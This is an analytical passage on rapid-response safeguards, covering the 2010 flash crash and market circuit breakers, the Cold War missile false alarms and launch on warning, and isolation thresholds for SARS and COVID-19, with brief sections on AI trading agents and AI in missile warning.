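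CME's software reacted to the price regardless of what caused it to move, so its detection lag and response time were both very short. It could also be set to trigger easily, because an unnecessary pause stops trading for only five seconds, which does far less harm than a false alarm in nuclear warning might. The same software had paused the E-mini several times in the years before, including during the financial crisis of 2008.

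The timing of the recovery suggests that the pause worked, though buyers might have returned without it, and one episode is not enough to tell. The pause covered only the futures market, so it did not directly protect the shares that traded at a penny.

After the close, exchanges cancelled trades in those shares at prices 60% or more away from the 2:40 level. They could do this because share trades then took three business days to settle, so the money and the shares had not finally changed hands. A market can tolerate many more bad trades if they can be cancelled. But someone who had sold at half the 2:40 price kept the loss, because the trade fell short of the 60% threshold.

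### Disputes over the cause

In their final report, the CFTC and SEC staffs traced the crash to the large sale, made when buyers were already scarce, and to the way other automated traders reacted to it. Kirilenko and colleagues broadly agree, but their study is not independent confirmation, because the staffs based their account of the trigger partly on an early version of it.

The role of the high-frequency traders is harder to settle. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. When buyers at the best price will take only a few more contracts, a fast trader sells to them first and then moves to the next price down. On a calm day, this makes the price change a few milliseconds sooner, but in a falling market it uses up the remaining buyers sooner, and the added volatility makes everyone hurry. Shortly before the pause,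 the high-frequency traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, roughly twice as many as buyers were still offering to take at 2:45:28.

The abstract of the published version reports a narrower finding, that these firms did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders from their behaviour over the previous three days, when those accounts made up about 34% of volume. They then compared how the accounts' holdings moved with prices, second by second, before and during the crash. The relationship stayed the same for the high-frequency traders but changed for slower intermediaries. The two versions are compatible, because behaviour that does little harm on an ordinary day can still worsen a crash. But because the high-frequency traders' pattern did not change, watching them for unusual behaviour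 would have given no warning.

Other researchers emphasise different causes. According to Kirilenko and colleagues' summary, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found signs that dealers were increasingly trading against better-informed customers in the hours before the crash, which gives dealers a reason to withdraw. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the usual link between the E-mini and the largest S&P 500 fund may have broken down, so that buyers in one market no longer supported prices in the other. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the mutual fund company never sold aggressively and only waited for buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen's records of the sale contradict this, since half of its orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price.

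In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader working from London, with manipulating the E-mini by placing large orders he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year, though how much his orders contributed to the crash remains disputed. Kirilenko and colleagues could not have seen the canceled orders because their data cover only completed trades.

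### Brakes on separate exchanges

Many exchanges trade the same US shares, and in 2010 each set its own rules for slowing trading. When a share's price moved sharply on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), the exchange slowed trading in that share to give more buyers time to arrive. Sellers who didn't want to wait could send their orders to other exchanges, which were still trading at normal speed but had fewer buyers. On this account, each slowdown protected the exchange that imposed it but pushed selling towards exchanges that hadn't slowed.

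CFTC and SEC staff treated this as a hypothesis in May 2010, and noted the opposite view that the slower trading had attracted buyers who absorbed some of the selling. The pattern of price falls doesn't fit the simplest version of the hypothesis well. About 70% of the securities with the most extreme falls were exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of shares or bonds and trade like a single share. Nearly all of these ETFs had their main listing on NYSE Arca, a separate exchange from the one with the slow mode. The slow mode could still have hurt them indirectly, if dealers became unwilling to buy a fund when they couldn't reliably sell the shares inside it.

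Two exchanges stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca in the minutes before 2:40 because it was slow to respond. Exchanges normally have to pass an order on to whichever exchange offers the best price, but they may stop if that exchange repeatedly takes more than a second to answer. The cutoff may have separated sellers from most buyers of ETFs.

CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require the same price limits for shares and the futures based on them, along with brief trading pauses like its own. These measures would operate across all markets at the same time.

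### The halts that followed

The United States already had market-wide trading halts in 2010, but they took effect only if the Dow Jones index fell 10%. The Dow's low on 6 May was about 9% below the previous close, so trading continued. In June 2010 the SEC approved the first uniform halts for individual shares. If the share price of a company in the S&P 500 moved 10% or more within five minutes, every exchange had to pause trading in it. In September the SEC extended the rule to about a thousand large companies and some funds.

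The limit up-limit down system later replaced these. It sets a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes and prevents trades outside it. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops. The band is a defence already in place, so it acts immediately, and the halt gives people time to respond. New thresholds for halting the whole market took effect in 2013. The SEC's *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* gives the current rules.

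| Halt | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole market, Level 1 | S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous close | 15 minutes, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| Whole market, Level 2 | S&P 500 falls 13% | 15 minutes, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| Whole market, Level 3 | S&P 500 falls 20% | Closed for the rest of the day |
| Single share or fund | Price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of its band, which is 5%, 10% or 20% for most securities | 5 minutes |

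The S&P 500 was down more than 8% at its lowest point on 6 May 2010, so today's Level 1 circuit breaker would have stopped the market for 15 minutes. The halt would also have delayed the recovery, which was well under way in the futures market within three minutes.

As COVID-19 spread in March 2020, the market-wide halt stopped trading on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, according to TD Ameritrade. A pause could not remove the obvious cause of these falls in share prices, but none of them reached Level 2.

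### 24 August 2015

The new halts had their first severe test on Monday 24 August 2015. Prices were falling around the world, and the E-mini reached its 5% limit before the stock market opened. The largest S&P 500 fund opened 5.2% down at 9:30 and was 7.8% down by 9:35, past the 7% fall that should have halted all trading.

The market-wide halt was never triggered because the S&P 500 index, on which it depends, was out of date. The index takes each company's latest price from the exchange where the company has its main listing. The NYSE's opening process is partly manual on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 companies. For the rest, the index still used Friday's closing prices. It fell only 5.2% at its lowest and stayed well above the prices at which people were trading until about 9:42, according to an SEC staff study summarised in Hedge Fund Alpha's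 *Equity Market Volatility*. By 9:40, the fund had already recovered past its opening price. An automatic halt that can act within milliseconds may still come too late if it relies on out-of-date prices.

InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reported that the single-share halts did go off, 1,278 times. ETFs accounted for about 85% of them, according to an estimate in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*. So many of the underlying shares were not yet trading that nobody could be sure what a fund was worth, and dealers had little reason to buy one just because its price was low.

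Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, examined how the halted funds differed from the rest. Of 1,569 ETFs, 302 had at least one halt. The quarter of funds that followed the S&P 500 most closely were 21 times as likely to halt as the quarter that followed it least, probably in part because investors who wanted to get out of the whole market sold those first. A surge in trading or a fall in the number of orders waiting to trade also made a halt more likely. A fund's size and the depth of its market on ordinary mornings predicted very little.

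Trading was harder to restart than to halt. Market participants who answered a survey submitted to the SEC said that a five-minute halt was too short for the underlying shares to settle, so some funds halted again as soon as they reopened. The price bands were twice as wide during the first 15 minutes of the day, so prices could fall in larger steps then than they could rise later. NYSE Arca also limited how far a fund's reopening price could be from its last trade, which kept the fund near a panic price if it had last traded at one. Respondents did credit the bands with preventing many trades at plainly mistaken prices, the kind that exchanges had to cancel in 2010.

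ICI, the trade association for US investment funds, concluded that the halts had worked and blamed the exchanges' uncoordinated rules for reopening. It had an interest in clearing the funds of blame, but the survey answers support it on this point. Regulators had made the rules for halting trading uniform in 2012 but left each exchange to decide how to reopen. The price bands no longer double in width at the opening, though they still do for most shares in the last 25 minutes of the day.

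### China and the rush to sell

China introduced a market-wide halt at the start of January 2016. If the CSI 300 index of large companies moved 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and if it moved 7%, the market closed for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index fell 5%, and its loss reached 7% within minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January the market closed for the day less than half an hour after opening, including the 15-minute halt. The regulator withdrew the system that evening, after four trading days.

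An expected trading halt can speed up selling because investors fear being unable to sell later. Suppose the index is down 5.5% and trading will stop for the day if the decline reaches 7%. An investor who may need cash that afternoon would normally wait to see whether prices recover, but now has to sell before the index falls another 1.5 percentage points or hold the shares overnight. Each such sale pushes the index closer to the threshold and gives other investors a stronger reason to sell quickly. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) derives this effect, which economists call the magnet effect, from a model of rational investors. In the model, having a halt rule makes prices more volatile and raises the chance of reaching the threshold, and that chance grows further as the price approaches it.

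China's thresholds made the problem worse. Only two percentage points separated the first halt from closure for the day, so the 15-minute pause mainly gave people time to queue up to sell. In the United States, the gap between the first halt (Level 1) and closure for the day is 13 points.

American regulators had made a milder version of the same mistake. In the late 1990s, the NYSE halted trading for 30 minutes when the Dow fell 350 points and for an hour when it fell 550. By April 1998, those drops were only about 4% and 6% of the index. On 27 October 1997, the Dow hit the first threshold, reopened half an hour later and fell to the second in less than 25 minutes. The SEC raised the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30% the following spring, out of concern that the old ones "might spark panic selling rather than stemming it", according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New 'Circuit Breakers'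 for Stock Trading*.

The evidence does not show that every halt has this effect. Chinese investors had other reasons to sell in January 2016, including a falling currency. A working group of exchanges and trading firms reviewed the American halts of March 2020 and concluded that they had calmed the market without causing harm, though the exchanges were judging their own system. The danger probably depends on how long people expect to be unable to trade and how close the threshold is to ordinary price movements. Few people would rush to sell to avoid a five-second pause. But five seconds is also too short for a person to judge whether a fall is justified, so a short pause relies on traders' computers to start buying again.

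### Crashes that last less than a second

If the half-second before CME's pause was typical of automated markets, much smaller crashes should be frequent. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues looked for them in US share prices from January 2006 to February 2011. They counted a crash when a share's price ticked down at least ten times in a row and fell more than 0.8% in under 1.5 seconds, and a spike when it rose by the same criteria. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, about 15 per trading day across the market.

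They also reported that the events became far more common at durations too short for a person to react. They noted that even a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds to realise that she is in checkmate. Their explanation is that only trading programs can act at these speeds, and that many of them choose from a small set of strategies using the same information, so crowds of them do the same thing at the same moment.

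*Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen et al., 2018) gives a simpler explanation for most of these events. In at least 60% of them, a single market order accounted for the largest part of the price change. The seller offered more than the highest bidders wanted to buy, so the rest of the order sold at lower and lower prices. Mini flash crashes became more frequent during the financial crisis because large market orders did. In a quarter of cases, the price had almost recovered after the next trade, but in fewer than 40% did it recover completely within a hundred trades.

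Braun and colleagues have the more direct evidence, since they traced price changes to particular orders, while Johnson and colleagues inferred that programs were interacting from the timing and number of events. Automated traders may still have contributed to the events Braun and colleagues studied, because up to 40% of those events had no dominant order, and a sell order moves the price further if programs have just withdrawn their offers to buy.

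The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If programs reacting to one another cause a cascade, a fast enough automatic pause could interrupt it between steps. A single oversized order is closer to the asteroid, because it does its damage in one jump and a pause afterwards prevents none of it. Protection against such an order has to be in place before it arrives, such as a broker's limit on order size or a price band outside which the exchange won't trade. The present bands of 5% or more would not stop a typical event of this kind, which moves the price by much less.

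### AI trading agents

AI agents that choose their own trades could revive Johnson and colleagues' explanation, because many of them might run on the same few models. In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) said that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Agents that respond alike to the same prompts or events could amplify a fall in prices. Breeden also doubted that a human could realistically approve everything agents do.

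Breeden asked whether markets will need new safeguards against a crash caused by malfunctioning AI, such as a kill switch that restricts or halts all trading. The Bank has not proposed a rule. It is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to find out which design features lead agents to herd. The simulations could also be used to explore whether firms should also give their agents public goals, such as stability.

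Early experiments are somewhat reassuring about imitation. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee put language models through a herding experiment that economists had run with people. Each trader receives a private, imperfect clue about an asset's value, sees what earlier traders did, and decides whether to buy, sell or do neither. The models relied mostly on their own clues and followed the crowd less than the human participants had. They could be made to herd when following others was profitable and the researchers explicitly told them to maximise profit. A trading firm would very likely give its agents that instruction.

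Breeden's concern applies even without imitation, because agents that never look at one another's trades will still sell together if they read the same news in the same way. Each trader in that experiment had its own clue, which would make such agreement less likely than in a real market, where everyone sees the same headlines. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, simulated a stock market of language-model traders and found that they kept closely to the strategies in their instructions. He warned that similar instructions could therefore produce correlated trading that affects market stability.

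A kill switch aimed only at AI agents could make a crash worse. In May 2010, high-frequency traders bought as well as sold, and they made up about 29% of E-mini volume on the day of the crash. Switching them off at 2:45 would have removed some of the few remaining buyers while the mutual fund company's program kept selling. A price-triggered halt for all traders avoids this, and no one has to work out which orders came from a faulty model. But AI agents could also rush to sell before the price reaches a known threshold, much faster than investors did in China.

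## Missile warning and the cost of false alarms

A country that launches nuclear missiles in response to a false alarm cannot recall them, and its leader may have less time to decide than the flash crash lasted.

### The time available

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. A missile launched from a submarine close to the coast can arrive much sooner. If even one nuclear explosion is unacceptable, any response has to work within the missile's flight time.

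Satellites pick up the heat of a missile's engine soon after launch, and radars on the ground later track the missile. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes this combination as a fundamental feature of the system, because the two kinds of sensor detect different physical effects and so can check each other. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports how much warning each American system could provide.

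| System | In use from | Warning before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Northern radars, for ICBMs | Early 1960s | About 15 minutes |
| Coastal radars, for submarine missiles | Mid-to-late 1960s | 3 to 7 minutes |
| Satellites, for ICBMs | Early 1970s | 25 to 30 minutes |

The president has only part of the missile's flight time to decide how to respond. According to NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, the launch process takes two minutes for American ICBMs and twelve for submarine missiles. Out of a half-hour flight, that leaves at most 28 minutes for a response with ICBMs or 18 for one with submarine missiles. In that time, officers must identify the attack, report it and present the options, and the president must choose. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) reports estimates that the president would have under 10 minutes.

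Submarine-launched missiles leave even less time to respond. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report a missile launch off the coast of Oregon. Odom wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The radar had actually detected a rocket body falling out of orbit.

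Odom could not have stopped a real missile in those minutes. Decades later, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) judged in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* that Russian and Chinese nuclear forces could still get through American missile defences. The people in the target cities can therefore be protected from a large attack only by preventing it. The main way to do that is deterrence, which means convincing the other side beforehand that retaliation would follow. Deterrence aims to prevent the first step of what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a leverage risk.

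A country can save the missiles in its silos from destruction by launching them, because a launch takes a few minutes, which fits within the warning time.

### Launch on warning

*Launch on warning* means firing missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the first warhead lands. Bombers can take off on a doubtful warning and turn back, and submarines at sea are hard to find. Missiles in silos sit at fixed locations and can't be recalled after launch, so a president who wants to be sure of using them must decide while the only evidence of an attack is sensor data.

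American doctrine was unlikely to allow a missile launch based on a warning system alone, according to a study from around 1960 in declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2019). Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defence secretary, reportedly said that the country would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it needed 10,000 missiles to make sure that enough survived an attack.

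Satellites then roughly doubled the warning time, and the idea gained support. In 1970, a Pentagon review panel warned that perhaps no president could be sure an attack was under way without confirmation that nuclear weapons had exploded. Nevertheless, by autumn 1979 the US war plan included an option to launch under attack.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live displays of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which collects sensor data and warns other command posts. The displays showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board.

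During the false alarm of November 9, 1979, the satellites and radars worked normally and showed no launches, as Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to Carter in a report that Odom forwarded to Brzezinski (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). Officers noticed the first anomalies within 60 seconds and ruled out an attack in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* states that the test data ran for three minutes and that NORAD needed eight minutes to be confident there was no attack.

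According to Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, Brzezinski was one minute from telephoning Carter about an attack by 2,200 missiles when Odom reported that other systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates the incident to November 1979, but Gates heard the story second-hand, and the hour (three in the morning) and the number of missiles also resemble those of the June 1980 alarm.

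A failing 46-cent chip caused that alarm. NORAD constantly sent messages to test its lines to the other command posts. These messages had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip turned some of the zeros into 2s. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and ICBMs, showed two missiles and soon afterwards 200. In less than two minutes, the command had ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

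According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning because the same display boards showed no sensor data indicating a launch. Command posts were also receiving different numbers, in a sequence that did not fit a real attack. At one point, the Pentagon's display listed missiles as having already landed. Even so, officers took 32 minutes to close the emergency conference, longer than an ICBM's flight.

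The fault came back on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the bomber crews stayed on alert for 17 minutes. NORAD's own display had never shown the false numbers, because its data arrived by another route. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, describes the repairs. NORAD gave the test messages a different format, added a display of what it was sending out, and moved software testing to a separate site that cost $16 million.

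The Soviet alarm came shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, at a bunker south of Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command. A satellite system that had entered service that year reported one American missile launch, then more, up to five in total. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that high clouds over a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors. The sun, the base and the satellite had lined up almost exactly, as they can near the equinox.

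Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he reported the alarm as false. According to *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025), the lack of radar confirmation added to his doubts. But this was weak evidence in the first minutes. Soviet radars gave at most 15 minutes of warning and the satellites perhaps 30, so radar could not have confirmed even a real attack until about 15 minutes after launch.

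Accounts differ on how close any of these alarms came to causing war. Podvig told Korducki that nobody would have launched on Petrov's information. The alert went up the chain of command automatically, but he said Soviet leaders would have ordered a strike only after nuclear explosions on their own soil, though an article he co-wrote in 2000 had called the incident "all but disastrous". The former American launch officer Bruce Blair argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet strategy as the warning systems improved.

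Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June 1980 alarms had in no way brought the United States close to nuclear war, because people had recognised the errors at every step. GAO testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be right, since the forces did react, but only with steps they could reverse. None of the alarms came at the height of a superpower crisis, when officers might have been more likely to believe them.

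### How often an alarm is real

A warning system can be very accurate and still produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an alarm is real:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) / P(alarm)

Divide a century into half-hours, each about as long as an ICBM's flight. There are 1,752,000 of them. Suppose that one contains a real attack, that the system detects 99% of attacks, and that it gives a false alarm in one quiet half-hour out of 10,000. It is then right 99.99% of the time. Over the century it gives an average of 0.99 true alarms and about 175 false ones:

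P(attack | alarm) = 0.99 / (0.99 + 175) ≈ 0.0056

Only about one alarm in 178 is real under these assumptions, which are more favorable than the historical record. From January 1979 to June 1980, American officers held 147 conferences to evaluate possible threats to North America. Four of these (five by GAO's count) led to a conference of more senior officers. That is nearly three a year, and none was an attack.

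Requiring two systems to agree helps enormously, provided that they fail independently.

| Situation | False alarms per century | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One system | 175 | 0.6% |
| Two such systems must agree, and they fail independently | 0.02 | 98% |
| Two must agree, but 1% of the first system's false alarms also affect the second | 1.8 | 36% |
| One system, in a crisis that makes an attack 1,000 times as likely | 175 | 85% |

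In the third row, a small shared weakness removes most of the benefit of a second system. Analysts at the arms company McDonnell Douglas argued in the 1970s that the chance of two different warning systems giving matching false alarms was "infinitesimal". But NORAD's computers handled data from all the sensors, so one fault there could look like an attack detected by several sensors. Officers recognised the errors because they could check the sensor data directly. Similarly, one satellite had reported all five launches in Petrov's case, so they were not independent evidence.

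The last row supports the view of Paul Nitze, a veteran US arms negotiator, that launch on warning is "inexcusably dangerous" during an intense crisis. Leaders in such a crisis would have good reason to take an alarm seriously, but a failing chip is no less likely to set off a false one.

### Acting fast and being right

Better evidence of an attack takes time to arrive. Northern radars can confirm a launch detected by satellite only about halfway through an ICBM's flight. Waiting for the first explosion removes nearly all doubt, but by then the defender's missile silos may have been destroyed.

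How much evidence to wait for depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the chance that the attack is real, F the harm from acting on a false alarm, and D the extra harm from failing to act during a real attack. Acting is worth it only if p × D is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means

p > F / (F + D)

Starting bomber engines on a false alarm does very little harm. If F is a thousandth of D, a 0.1% chance of a real attack is enough to justify starting them, and a single alarm in the first row of the table meets that threshold. For launching missiles, F could be a nuclear war that would otherwise not have happened. If F is ten times D, the chance of a real attack must be above 91%, which only the two fully independent systems provide.

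Supporters of launch on warning expect it to help mainly by deterring an attack. Harold Brown argued in 1970, before he became defence secretary, that an enemy who might hit only empty silos would find a first strike "relatively risky and unattractive". Chambers and colleagues, whose institute did their study at Congress's request, also want to keep the option. They write that every past false missile warning was caught before it led to a presidential decision on using nuclear weapons. They also warn that a president who hesitates too long could lose the chance to limit further attacks.

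Critics reply that the option relies heavily on fallible sensors. Odom himself had urged the White House to cancel it in the autumn of 1979. He thought the warning systems weren't good enough to show that American silos were under attack, and pointed out that the planned response would hit Soviet silos that were already empty. Blair argued that including the option in war plans weakened an older safeguard, the requirement to confirm an attack before retaliating.

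The option to launch on warning can deter an enemy as long as the enemy can't rule out that a president would use it. In a directive, President Reagan sought to leave Soviet planners uncertain about this while stating that the United States would not rely on launching on warning. But the option is credible only if crews practise it and missiles stand ready, and that readiness also makes a mistaken launch possible.

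Chambers and colleagues' findings weaken the case for using the option. They consider a massive attack on American nuclear forces extremely unlikely and expect submarines at sea to survive one. A president who waited would lose many ICBMs but could still retaliate, so D is much smaller than for a country with all its weapons in silos. They recommend making the forces and their communications harder to destroy, which would lower D further and give a president more reason to wait.

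### Missile defence and AI

The United States is trying to add a defence that acts during an attack. In January 2025, President Trump ordered work on a missile shield for the whole country, later named Golden Dome. The plan includes interceptors in space that would hit missiles during the few minutes when their engines are still burning, so people would have almost no time to approve each shot. Automating this decision is easier to justify than automating retaliation, because an interceptor fired by mistake does far less harm than a nuclear missile fired by mistake.

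A missile shield would have to be nearly perfect to protect a country once a large attack had started. If it stopped 95% of 1,000 warheads, 50 would still get through. An American shield could also give a rival a stronger reason to launch its own missiles on warning, if the rival expected the shield to stop the few it had left after an American first strike.

AI could help officers interpret sensor data faster, leaving more of a missile's flight time for the decision. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement does not settle how much AI should do before a leader decides. A president with a few minutes to act would have little real control if the only evidence were an AI system's conclusion. In June 1980, officers found the error because they could compare the computer's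 output with the sensor data.

An AI system that analyses the same satellite data is also not a second independent source as the table defines it. Its developers could not test it on a real nuclear missile attack, since none has happened, so they would have to rely partly on simulations.

In the 1980s, the Soviet Union developed a different answer to the time pressure, a system called Perimeter. If contact with the leadership was lost and nuclear weapons were exploding, it let a few officers in a bunker launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the remaining ICBMs. Leaders who trust such a system have less reason to launch early, because retaliation no longer depends on their survival. But Perimeter also left the final decision to a handful of people, and it was so automated that Blair was uneasy when he learned of it.

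## SARS, influenza and COVID-19: spread before symptoms

An epidemic usually leaves weeks to respond, compared with minutes for a missile attack. But health workers can isolate only people they know to be infected, and some diseases spread from people who still feel well. Two related coronaviruses show how much this matters. Health authorities stopped SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome) in 2003, after 8,098 cases and 774 deaths, without a vaccine or a proven treatment. COVID-19 has killed millions of people since 2020, and its virus still circulates.

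Epidemiologists had a way to tell such diseases apart long before COVID-19. In *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004) asked when two simple measures are enough to stop a new disease: isolating people with symptoms, and tracing and quarantining the people they may have infected.

### What the model measures

The model follows a typical infected person over time. Let β(τ) be the rate at which the person infects others τ days after catching the disease, and S(τ) the chance that the person still has no symptoms by then. The basic reproduction number R₀ is the area under the first curve:

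R₀ = ∫ β(τ) dτ

The *generation time*, Tg, is the average time between a person's infection and the infections that person causes. An epidemic's doubling time is roughly 0.69 × Tg / (R₀ − 1). If R₀ is 3, cases double about every day when the generation time is three days, and about every three days when it is nine.

Fraser and colleagues added a third quantity, θ. It is the share of transmission that happens before the infecting person has symptoms, or that comes from people who never develop any:

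θ = (1 / R₀) × ∫ β(τ) S(τ) dτ

Each infected person has their own detection lag, and θ is the share of their onward infections that occur during it. Contact tracers can estimate θ from the first few hundred cases of a new disease by finding out whether each infecting person had symptoms when they passed it on.

### When isolation is enough

Without any countermeasure, each case infects θR₀ people before symptoms and (1 − θ)R₀ people afterwards. Isolating the sick does nothing about the infections before symptoms. It prevents a share ε of the later ones, where ε stands for how well isolation works. The reproduction number under isolation is therefore

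R = θR₀ + (1 − ε)(1 − θ)R₀ = R₀[1 − ε(1 − θ)]

R here is a number of infections, not a response time. The outbreak shrinks if R is below 1. An ε of 0.9 can mean that nine in ten sick people are perfectly isolated, or that all of them are isolated and become 90% less infectious.

If isolation is perfect, ε is 1 and R is θR₀. Perfect isolation therefore succeeds only if θ < 1/R₀, which means each person infects, on average, fewer than one other before anyone notices. The same threshold applied to blocking infected computers one at a time.

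The generation time does not appear in this condition. In the model, if people isolate the moment they fall ill, a disease that doubles every day is no harder to stop than one that doubles every month. But people who stay in circulation while ill keep infecting others, so a delay in isolation has the same effect as a higher θ, and a day's delay does more harm when the generation time is short. Fraser and colleagues left delays out of their main results to show the best that isolation could achieve.

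### Estimates for four diseases

They then estimated R₀ and θ from published studies. The last column of the table is 1/θ, the highest R₀ at which perfect isolation could still stop the disease.

| Disease | R₀ | θ | Highest R₀ that perfect isolation can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 in Hong Kong | Below 11% | At least 9 |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | 0 to 20% | At least 5 |
| Pandemic influenza | Below 21 | 30% to 50% | 2 to 3.3 |
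| HIV | Up to about 5 | Above 80% | At most 1.25 |

The SARS figure for θ is an upper bound. Patients shed the most virus five to ten days after falling ill, and Fraser and colleagues chose the assumptions that gave the largest θ consistent with that timing. They knew of no confirmed case of transmission before symptoms. *Asymptomatic SARS Coronavirus Infection among Healthcare Workers, Singapore* (Wilder-Smith, Teleman and colleagues, 2005) later found that 7.5% of exposed health workers had caught SARS without symptoms, but such infections raise θ only if they spread to other people.

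HIV is less transmissible than smallpox on these figures, but far harder to stop by isolation because the symptoms of AIDS appear years after infection. Fraser and colleagues concluded that tracing contacts and persuading AIDS patients to give up risky behaviour would have done little to control the early pandemic, even though HIV spreads slowly.

The influenza estimate needs more caution because its upper limit for R₀, 21, comes from a 1978 outbreak in a boys' boarding school, where people live much closer together than in most places. Seasonal influenza has a median R₀ of only 1.28, according to *Influenza and COVID‐19*, partly because many people have some immunity. Perfect isolation of people with symptoms could control a new strain with an R₀ of 1.8 even if half of its transmission came before symptoms. In practice, there is little time to isolate them. Influenza has an incubation period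 of about two days and an infectious period of three or four, so an office worker who feels ill at noon and goes home at six has already used up a good part of the time available.

### What contact tracing adds

Contact tracing can prevent some of the spread that isolation misses. When a sick person goes into isolation, health workers look for the people that person has already infected and quarantine them, preferably before they infect anyone else.

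Fraser and colleagues simulated contact tracing, assuming that tracers immediately find every contact of an isolated patient. Tracing added little when θ was very low, because isolation was already enough, and neither measure made much difference when θ was very high. In between, tracing could cut transmission by up to a further factor of four if isolation was more than 90% effective. Tracing depends on good isolation because tracers can only look for the contacts of patients who have been identified.

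Of the four diseases, smallpox is the one against which contact tracing helps most. With an R₀ of 10 and a θ (the share of transmission that occurs before or without symptoms) of 20%, isolating 90% of the sick leaves R at 2.8, but the simulations predicted that adding perfect tracing would control the outbreak. Fraser and colleagues attributed other researchers' more pessimistic conclusions about smallpox to unrealistically high values of θ. Smallpox causes a fever before the rash, so θ would be lower if patients isolated themselves at the first fever rather than waiting for the rash. For influenza, even 90% effective quarantine and tracing would probably fail.

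### The two coronaviruses compared

SARS and COVID-19 have similar reproduction numbers. With an R₀ of 3, a θ of 0.11 and isolation that is 90% effective, SARS gives

R = 3 × [1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.11)] ≈ 0.6

This leaves a fair margin for delay. Late in the outbreak, patients in Hong Kong still took two days or more to reach hospital, but θ could have risen to 0.26 before R reached 1.

For COVID-19, the median R₀ in a review of 12 early studies from China was 2.79, as reported in *The reproduction rate of severe acute respiratory syndrome coronavirus 2 different variants*. To estimate θ, He, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal dynamics in viral shedding and transmissibility of COVID-19*, studied 77 pairs of people in which one had infected the other. They inferred that 44% of the transmission came before symptoms:

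R = 2.8 × [1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.44)] ≈ 1.4

Even perfect isolation would leave R at about 1.2. This estimate is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the 44% runs from 25% to 69%.

| Assumptions | R₀ | θ | R with 90% isolation | R with perfect isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 3 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| COVID-19, central estimate of θ | 2.8 | 0.44 | 1.39 | 1.23 |
| COVID-19, lowest θ in the interval | 2.8 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
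| COVID-19, highest θ in the interval | 2.8 | 0.69 | 2.02 | 1.93 |
| COVID-19, estimates by Ferretti and colleagues | 2.0 | 0.62 | 1.32 | 1.24 |

As an estimate of θ, the 44% has two opposing biases. Many of the pairs came from places that were already looking for cases and quarantining them. These measures prevent later infections, so a larger share of the remaining ones occur before the infector has symptoms, which would make the estimate too high. But the 44% leaves out transmission from people who never develop symptoms, which would make it too low.

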